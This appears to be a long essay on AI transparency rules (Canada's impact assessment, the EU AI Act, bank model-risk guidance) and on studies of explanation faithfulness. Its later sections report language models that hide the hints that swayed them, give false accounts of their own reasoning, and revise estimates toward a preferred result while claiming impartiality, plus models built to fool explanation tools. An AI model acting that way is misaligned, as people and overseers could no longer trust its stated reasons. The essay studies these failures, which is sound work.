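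The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that the department that wants a system answers at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The department then publishes the results. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and another 41 about safeguards, such as consultation and audit trails. A department that gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards can take 15% off its risk score. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

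A system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which is Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. The discount lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which appears to make it Level II, where the software can make the final decision alone.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. In the table below, the peer review row follows the current rules in the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's earlier proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the adopted wording may differ in places.

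| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | Same as Level I | Notice that also directs people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works in general | The published account, plus reasons for anyone who is refused a benefit or service or faces regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
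| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert, with a published report or summary | Same as Level II | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone, but staff check its quality and can overrule it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

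The previous version required no notice at Level I, so people could be subject to a system without knowing that it existed. From Level II up, the reasons must include the main factors behind the output, such as the scores or weights, and how officers used it. That duty is no stricter at Levels III and IV, but the amount of checking by experts, officials and ministers increases.

The scheme doesn't ban models that are too complex to follow. The questionnaire asks whether the algorithm will be difficult to explain, but all the questions about the algorithm are worth only 15 of the 169 points. Even the questions about the impact on people are worth fewer points (52) than those about data (55). A system that scored the maximum for impact and zero on everything else would have 31% of the points, which is Level II.

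Canada limits secrecy more firmly. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it, including every released version of its components, if an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The government can also authorise outsiders to do the testing, with safeguards against leaks. A department therefore can't sign a contract that would leave it like the Wisconsin court, which had to rule on a score it couldn't examine. However, the 2024 proposal deleted the directive's duty to release source code that the government owns.

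### A separate level for each group

A system can be transparent to one group and opaque to another, and a single transparency level can hide this difference. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, therefore grades transparency separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

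For users, level 1 is accessible information about how the system behaves, such as a manual with examples. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to what she needs to know. Level 3 is roughly explicability, and level 4 comes close to Weld and Bansal's "what-if" test of intelligibility.

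A hospital buying a robot to carry medicines might ask for level 3 transparency for its nurses, level 1 for visitors, and a much higher level for accident investigators, who need detailed recordings. It can write these levels into the specification before anyone builds the robot, or use them to assess one already on sale. The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of what a system does, so a reason invented by a chatbot wouldn't qualify for level 3. Whoever applies the standard chooses the levels, whereas Canada attaches duties to each level.

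### A film recommender and a refused benefit

Under the method of Beaudouin and colleagues, a film recommender needs only a notice that software chooses the suggestions and a short description of what it takes into account. The audience is someone choosing what to watch, the harm is a dull evening, and she can correct the mistake by picking another film. Any type of model can meet this requirement. The answer would change if the company used the same software to choose news videos for millions of people. The harm would then come from the combined effect of many small choices. The reasons for a single suggestion would not reveal that effect, so access for outside researchers would be more useful.

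Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit and the office turns her down. She needs to know why in time to appeal, the tribunal needs to check the decision, and the public needs to know whether the office treats some groups worse than others. She may lose her home before anyone corrects a mistake. The office must therefore give notice, publish documentation, give reasons specific enough to dispute, and allow auditors access.

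For conditions that the law sets out exactly, such as age and length of residence, a rule list can meet all of this. Canada's directive wouldn't apply to such a system, because it excludes software that applies clear legal criteria without judgement. This exclusion is odd, because a programmer can still get the age calculation wrong, and the claimant would still need to know that her age was the reason for the decision.

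Whether her illness prevents her from working is a matter of judgement, and the office might want a large language model to read the medical reports and recommend a decision. The model could also write out its reasons, but they might not be the real ones. The office then has four choices:

- **Another model.** Officers could record specific facts, such as how far she can walk and how often she needs help, and a published scorecard could add them up.
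- **A narrower use.** The language model could find the relevant pages in a long medical file and leave the assessment to an officer. Or the office could use software only to approve clear cases, like the health insurer that Buijsman describes.
- **Other safeguards.** An officer could review each recommendation and write her own reasons, with an independent appeal and regular audits.
- **Refusal.** The office could decide not to automate this part of the work.

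Safeguards alone look like the weakest choice. An officer who has already seen the recommendation may just find reasons to support it, and the claimant would get a human explanation of a decision the software made. Using the software more narrowly avoids this problem and still saves time. If the office uses a scorecard, the points have to leave room for unusual illnesses, or the office will make bad decisions even though it can explain them clearly.

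### A medical image reader

The mole detector can do as much harm as a refused benefit, but a doctor uses its output, and the clinic can eventually find out whether it was right. The patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. Investigators need records if something goes wrong, and the regulator needs to know how well the detector works for different kinds of patient.

That supports requiring notice, published test results for each group, a trial against ordinary care, logs, and access for auditors, but not a full explanation of each reading. Neural networks can meet these requirements if the provider and the clinic do the work, but they can't meet the House of Lords committee's standard, because nobody can fully explain their readings.

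A regulator who kept that standard would have few good alternative models. A network like the one Rudin's team built for birds is only a partial answer. Limiting the detector to the role of second reader alongside a dermatologist, similar to the approach in the Swedish study of breast screening, is more promising. Refusal makes sense for patients the trial didn't cover. If the trial included few people with dark skin, the clinic shouldn't use the detector alone to send such patients home until someone has tested it on many more of them.

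### A language model with no fixed application

The method doesn't fit a general-purpose language model, because the first step is to identify the context of use, which the provider doesn't know. The same model might suggest a film to one user and summarise a medical file for a benefits office. If the provider had to meet the strictest requirement for any possible use, it couldn't sell the model at all, but if it only had to meet the lightest, the benefits office would have very little information about the model.

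The obvious solution is to divide the duties between provider and deployer. The provider can publish what it knows about the model's training, tests and faults, and let outside evaluators examine it, without knowing how each customer will use it. The deployer then assesses its own use. Under Canada's scheme, for example, each department assesses the system it plans to run. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes an assistant that searches policies on federal employees' pay and summarises them for the staff who handle pay cases, with links to the original documents. This is a good example of a narrow use, because staff can follow the links to check a summary without knowing how the software wrote it. The department rated another AI assistant, a prototype for clearing a backlog of pay cases, Level II in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*.

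Current language models can meet the requirements for notice, documentation and outside access, but they can't reliably give true reasons for each output. If a use requires such reasons, the deployer has the same four choices as the benefits office.

Some uses have no deployer to assess them. If a claimant asks a public chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit and it wrongly says no, she may never apply. No office has made a decision, so nobody owes her reasons, and no department has filled in a questionnaire to assess the use. The provider can foresee questions like this even though it didn't build the chatbot for them. Policy could reasonably require the provider to test the chatbot's answers to common questions and direct people to the official rules. An agent makes the problem harder because it may move from searching for forms to filling them in without anyone deciding that its application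 has changed.

### Departments that mark their own work

Grading works only if each system gets the right grade, and in Canada the department that wants the system assigns it. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how this can go wrong. The department faced about 300,000 recalculations of employment insurance claims a year, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a random forest to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the claims predicted to stay unchanged and concentrate on the others.

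This could help claimants, because officers would more quickly reach the people who were owed money. But the department rated the system Level I, so the rules at the time required no notice or peer review. The department answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but later in the same form it said the system couldn't produce reasons for its decisions. It also said that people claiming employment insurance weren't particularly vulnerable.

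The department acknowledged that the worst case was someone who was due a higher benefit but whose claim the model marked as unchanged. It reported that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". If this means that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are, one closed claim in ten would be a mistake. But it could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, in which case the figure doesn't show how many closed claims would be mistakes. Officers do random spot checks and will recalculate any claim if the claimant asks about it, but claimants who haven't been notified have little reason to ask.

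The 2025 changes deal with part of this. If the government adopted the notice rule as proposed, the department would now have to tell claimants about the system. The revised questionnaire, set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), includes a question about how badly the system could affect people it wrongly overlooks. But the department still answers that question itself and decides whether its algorithm is hard to explain. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, the department is instructed to pick the option with the lowest score, so gaps in its knowledge of the system can lower the rating.

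Peer reviewers must check the rating first, which is a real safeguard at Levels II to IV. Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that wrongly rates its system at Level I also avoids the experts who might have noticed the mistake. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Deshaies, an official whose team helps agencies with their assessments, thought in 2024 that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Agencies don't have to work with his team, though he suggested that their assessments tend to be more robust when they do.

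Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Unknown answers could get the highest score instead of the lowest, and outside experts could check a random sample of Level I ratings. Legislators could also assign levels to particular uses, as the EU has done with the risk tiers in its AI Act. That would stop departments from arguing their way into a lower level, but a fixed list will miss uses that legislators didn't foresee.

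### Low grades for people with little power

An honest assessor can also set the grade too low by measuring harm in the wrong way. In a test that compares costs and benefits in euros, a wrongly refused mortgage of €300,000 may count for far more than a wrongly refused welfare benefit of €400 a month. But the mortgage applicant can probably try another bank, while the claimant may be unable to pay for food. Canada's questionnaire asks whether the effects of a decision are reversible, but that also depends on who is affected, since a company with lawyers can reverse a refusal that a sick person with no savings can't.

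Exemptions can have the same effect. Canada's directive covers decisions about entry to the country, including those about non-Canadians, so it protects some people with very little political influence. But it excludes national security systems, and the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding law. The government encourages departments that use national security systems in administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Someone whom such a system wrongly flags can't insist that the department follow them, and may not know about the flag.

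Setting a minimum that applies at every grade is one way to keep the advantages of grading without this risk. Anyone who loses a benefit, a job or a permit through an automated system could get notice and reasons, and the grade would determine only how much additional documentation, testing and outside review the system needs. Where secrecy is justified, as in some police and security work, the person might have to do without the reasons. An inspector with security clearance should then be able to see the file and overturn the decision, because the person affected can't contest evidence she isn't allowed to see.

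## Whether explanations are true to the model and help the people who receive them

A right to explanation protects people only if the reasons they receive are true and they can use them. Researchers can test both conditions, which supporters of the right tend to assume and critics tend to doubt.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, wrote that the benefits of explainability still had to be proven in practice. They divided faithfulness into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if it describes the model correctly, and complete if it gives enough information to work out the output. A letter that gives an applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal could be sound but incomplete if her postcode counted just as much.

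### Heat maps of a scrambled network

If a heat map shows what an image network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing trained networks' weights with random numbers. They started at the output end, worked back one layer at a time, and redrew the maps after each step. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks could memorise those images, with more than 95% accuracy, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

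Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. With some other methods, the maps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, although the maps' underlying values no longer matched the originals, so someone looking at the picture could easily have missed the difference.

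The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. A heat map that traces a tumour may therefore show only where the image has edges, not what the model relied on.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images in the test. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting the right object. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a hospital much, because nobody knows what the correct map of a real scan would look like.

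Doctors can at least compare the maps with their own judgement. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Saporta and colleagues, in which all seven heat-map methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. This is a good reason not to use the maps to find disease, but it doesn't prove that they were unfaithful. If a network was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight that part.

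### Several explanations of one prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction to see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where, according to one method, a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and, according to another, towards approval.

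Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the k most important inputs that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of method A ∩ top k of method B| / k

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only inputs that both methods put in the same position. If one method lists missed payments, debt and income, and the other lists debt, income and missed payments, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

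The team compared six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. Some pairs agreed well. For example, the rankings from two methods that divide photographs into patches had a correlation of 0.90.

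When 25 academics and practitioners saw conflicting explanations, in 86% of their responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way of choosing.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods calculate different things. With the logistic lender from earlier, for example, two methods can rank the inputs differently and both be correct. One reports how steeply the log-odds rise with each input. This gives the model's weights, 0.8 for missed payments and 2 for debt, so debt ranks first. The other multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure, and it ranks missed payments first, at 2.4 against 1.2 for debt.

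This reply partly defends the methods, but it doesn't solve the applicant's problem. She gets one list of reasons and probably isn't told which question it answers. The lender chooses the method and could pick the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. Changing the model can also change the reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that agree in their predictions can still differ in the reasons attributed to them.

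A dishonest lender could go beyond picking a convenient explanation method and build a model whose explanations hide its bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can be built to decide purely by race or sex and still look harmless under two popular explanation methods. The model's decisions about real people stayed just as biased, so an examiner could have caught the bias by comparing those decisions across groups, but not by reading the explanations alone.

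### What language models leave out

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer, then checking whether the written reasoning includes it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that letter even when it was wrong, and that their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

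Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are specially trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer key hidden in the question's data. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The team also studied models trained in settings where exploiting hints earned a higher reward. These models learned to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

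In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints changed the answer to the wrong one in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and didn't reliably increase with model size.

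How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

Young's figures are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. But the two aren't directly comparable, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the studies probably judged acknowledgement differently. The way acknowledgement is judged can change the results a lot. When Young also scored the answers with a looser method that accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, the rate for the professor's hints rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A regulator who set a minimum rate of faithful reasoning would have to specify the test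 in detail, or providers could pass by choosing a lenient one.

Users often see only the final answer. Young's keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the information may be too strong, but a person who relies on the answer is misled either way. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the 11 models it tested almost never mentioned hints unprompted but said they had noticed them when asked directly, though a user who doesn't know there was a hint has no reason to ask.

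Models can also give false accounts when nobody has planted anything. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined exact arithmetic with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

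### A sentence about religion

Tests on realistic decisions are more relevant to policy than tests with planted answer keys, which few people will encounter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to make decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. They wrote pairs of applications that differed in one respect, then counted how often the decision changed and how often the model gave the difference as a reason.

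On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

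A lender that turned this reasoning into a refusal letter would cite the applicant's debts. The letter would look normal and its contents might be true, but it would omit the fact that changed the decision. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons accurately, and neither the lender nor the applicant could see that the letter didn't meet this requirement.

The other models also had hidden preferences. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in good English 4.8 percentage points more often and those with a formal tone 4.4 points more often. In all three tasks, the hidden preferences about gender favoured women and those about race favoured minorities, though the team warns that other differences between the edited applications may have affected which groups were favoured. They also note that some hidden factors might be legitimate.

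The test seems reasonably reliable. When the team told a model to secretly favour certain applicants, the test found 85% of the planted preferences. It never mistook an openly stated preference for a hidden one. But it can find only preferences that a person or another model has specified for testing.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that tests with hints are too harsh. A model makes a vast number of calculations and any readable account must omit most of them, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false.

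Researchers took answers from three small models that had failed the usual test and checked whether the written reasoning had affected the answer. In one check, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% in one. In another check, they retrained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For one Llama model, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where they could run this check. The written reasoning therefore often had some effect on the answer.

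They also asked what would happen if a model had several chances to explain itself. If a hint sways n answers and c of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one answer in ten mentions the hint, a selection of five has a 50% chance of including it. For the professor's hints, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 answers for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in hidden data or visual markings, extra answers hardly helped, which is what one would expect if the model wasn't going to mention them at all.

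This rightly corrects the claim that written reasoning is worthless, and engineers who can generate 16 answers may learn something from it. But a refused applicant gets only one letter. If her religion appears in only one of every ten letters a model writes, she will probably never know that it mattered.

In practice, it can also be hard to tell whether an explanation is false or only incomplete. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an estimate that could fall on the good or bad side of a threshold. The model often reached a figure on the bad side, then revised its assumptions until the estimate fell on the good side. Its reasoning almost always included an intention to be unbiased. The reasoning was useful as evidence because a careful reader could spot the revisions, but it was misleading as an explanation.

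Many researchers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about it, and estimated that 21.7% depended on the reasoning being an accurate account of what the model did. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did. They accept the use of written reasoning, but want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test it and publish the results.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

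An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help anyone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a favourable analysis later. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how much each fact counted, while others saw only the predicted price.

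As expected, people who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. Being able to guess a model's predictions is close to what intelligibility means here, so readable models do provide it. But they didn't follow the model's good predictions any more closely than the others did. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it made a big mistake, such as overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them.

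This is a difficulty for Rudin's argument for readable models, because the participants saw the model itself rather than an imitation of it. But the doctors in the pneumonia project did spot the asthma rule. They were reviewing the model before anyone used it and had time to question each rule, while the participants had to examine the model and estimate a price at the same time. Readable models may be more useful for checking a system in advance than for catching its mistakes one decision at a time.

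### Accepting wrong advice

Professionals who use AI advice need to know when to ignore it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

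That result seems to hold for language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation to an answer made people rely on the answer more, even when it was wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give readers something to check, though readers have to notice the contradiction first.

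Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were largest on tasks that involved making decisions. Adding explanations of the AI system's output made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task than the AI system. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%.

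This average undermines a common defence of opaque systems, that an explanation and a human reviewer will together catch the errors. It doesn't mean that people should hand their decisions over to whichever system scores best, because it covers many different tasks, and a hospital or a benefits office may want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy.

### Poor explanations and artificial tasks

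Defenders of explanations reply that many of these studies tested bad explanations, or tested them on people with no expertise and nothing at stake. Both complaints have some merit. Estimating apartment prices for a small fee isn't much like deciding whether to admit a patient. And if some heat maps barely depend on the network, they are unlikely to help doctors judge it.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients described in written cases. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when heat maps were added as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, and this difference between having and not having heat maps could have been due to chance. So the clinicians'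 expertise didn't protect them from the biased model, and the explanations hardly did either, though better explanations than heat maps might have worked.

By contrast, the experiments on apartment prices used an artificial task, but the explanation was about as faithful as possible, since participants saw the model's own weights. None of these studies gave faithful explanations to professionals making real decisions, so the defenders' reply remains largely untested. Some support for it comes from the language-model experiment, where sources helped, and from Buijsman's finding that a few explanations designed for a specific task reduced blind trust. The results therefore leave open the possibility that explanations can help, but they do show that a provider who claims an explanation helps its users should have to test it on them.

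### Who gets something out of an explanation

Developers probably benefit most from explanations because they can check them by removing an input, retraining the model or trying another method. A wrong explanation therefore wastes some of their time but does little other harm. However, O'Shaughnessy notes that data scientists tend to prefer methods that match their intuition. This preference makes them less likely to discover when their intuition is wrong.

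Auditors can follow up leads too, but they must consider that someone may want to mislead them. The work by Slack and colleagues is a reason not to accept a clean explanation as proof that a model is fair. Paired applications like those of Arcuschin and colleagues are better evidence, because they measure what changes the decision. A language model's written reasoning can help auditors even if it is incomplete. A plan to cheat, or an estimate that keeps changing until it comes out right, is worth investigating, though auditors learn much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

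Professional users have the least time to check an AI system's recommendations. A doctor with a full waiting room or a loan officer with forty files can't run experiments on each one. For them, the evidence favours explanations they can verify quickly, such as a link to the right page of a medical file, over ones that merely sound convincing.

Researchers have paid much less attention to the people affected by decisions. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people several styles of explanation for imaginary decisions about things like loans and insurance, and asked how just the decisions seemed. The style mattered mainly when people could compare several, but a real applicant usually gets only one. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a decision that seems just may still be wrong.

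It would be more useful to know whether people who get reasons find more errors, win more appeals or get the loan next time. American lenders have sent applicants letters giving reasons since the 1970s, but according to O'Shaughnessy, some analysts think the letters are rarely written for consumers and rarely give them anything to act on. That criticism concerns how lenders write the letters and doesn't show that reasons are useless to applicants. An applicant can use a letter to correct a mistake in her record even if she doesn't understand the model, but she is also the person least able to tell whether something is missing from the letter.

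## What laws now require and what they have produced

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Most of the AI rules in force or on the way in December 2026 instead require notices, documents, test results or access for officials. These rules may help a refused applicant indirectly, but they rarely oblige anyone to tell her why she was turned down.

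### The tiers of the EU AI Act

Article 50, the lightest tier of the AI Act, is about notice. Providers of chatbots that talk to the public must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission has published guidelines on them. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

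A label matters because people can't question a system they don't know about, but it doesn't explain the system or let anyone inspect or understand it.

The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation of the system's design, data and tests before selling the system. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. Both duties serve scrutiny by officials, who can demand the documentation and training data. Officials can also get the source code if the other evidence doesn't settle whether the system complies, but applicants can't see any of this material.

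Article 13 comes closest to requiring intelligibility. A system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do.

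These articles specify who has to understand the system, which many demands for intelligibility leave out, but not how well. A loan officer with a logistic model can predict how a higher income would change a score. She can't do so with a tree ensemble and a list of Shapley shares, and it is unclear from the text whether the list is enough. A provider could also argue from the words "where applicable" that it has nothing to describe if its system has no means of explaining its output. The Act's direct right to an explanation, in Article 86, is separate and probably can't help anyone yet.

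Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most powerful models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Officials therefore get most of the evidence for scrutiny, while companies that build on the model get some help in understanding it and the public gets the training summary.

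### Why the high-risk rules moved

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This delays the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and the product rules, originally due in August 2027, by 12 months.

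The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. EU product laws usually set a goal and leave the details to standards bodies, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Article 13 depends heavily on these standards because "sufficiently transparent" is too vague to build to. Without a standard, the maker of a mole detector might spend a year adding heat maps and then learn that officials wanted error rates by skin colour. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the delay would give policymakers more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines.

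The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have let it bring the rules forward if it decided that adequate compliance tools existed, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The final regulation instead sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the rules will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

Many governments weren't ready either. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that would enforce the Act. If the rules had taken effect that August, companies in most of the EU would have had duties they couldn't interpret and no full set of authorities to ask.

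However, the delay gives a provider with an opaque product a reason to launch it before the new rules start, because systems already on the market are mostly exempt.

### Challenge from inside the bank

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the American bank guidance that O'Shaughnessy used as an example of a flexible policy. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

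The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning review by independent experts with the standing to get faults fixed. Suppose a reviewer notices that a scorecard gives newcomers more points than people who have lived at the same address for five years. She may keep quiet if she reports to the manager who built the scorecard, and even an excellent memo may not get it fixed if she is independent but junior.

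The bank itself carries out this scrutiny, and explanations are one of several tools for it. According to the guidance, reviewers may find it more practical to measure a model's interpretability or compare the model with others than to examine its theory.

The agencies won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the new guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's logistic model but not a language model that reads applicants' payslips. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion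 piece in the trade publication American Banker, complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial companies. It applies to models of every kind. Each company must list its models and give each one a risk rating, based on factors such as the model's complexity, autonomy and effects on customers. Models with higher ratings need more documentation, closer review and approval by someone more senior.

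OSFI's *Guideline E-23* is a private-sector version of the graded approach that Canada's government uses for its own departments. How explainable a model has to be may depend on its purpose, its autonomy, the law and its possible effects on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then checks whether the model meets that requirement. According to the letter published with the guideline, OSFI added much of this after companies asked for more guidance on explainability. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline bans no type of model, but a company may have to restrict a risky model or choose another approach. The guideline shares a weakness with the federal questionnaire, because the company that wants the model also sets its rating.

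### What frontier developers have to publish

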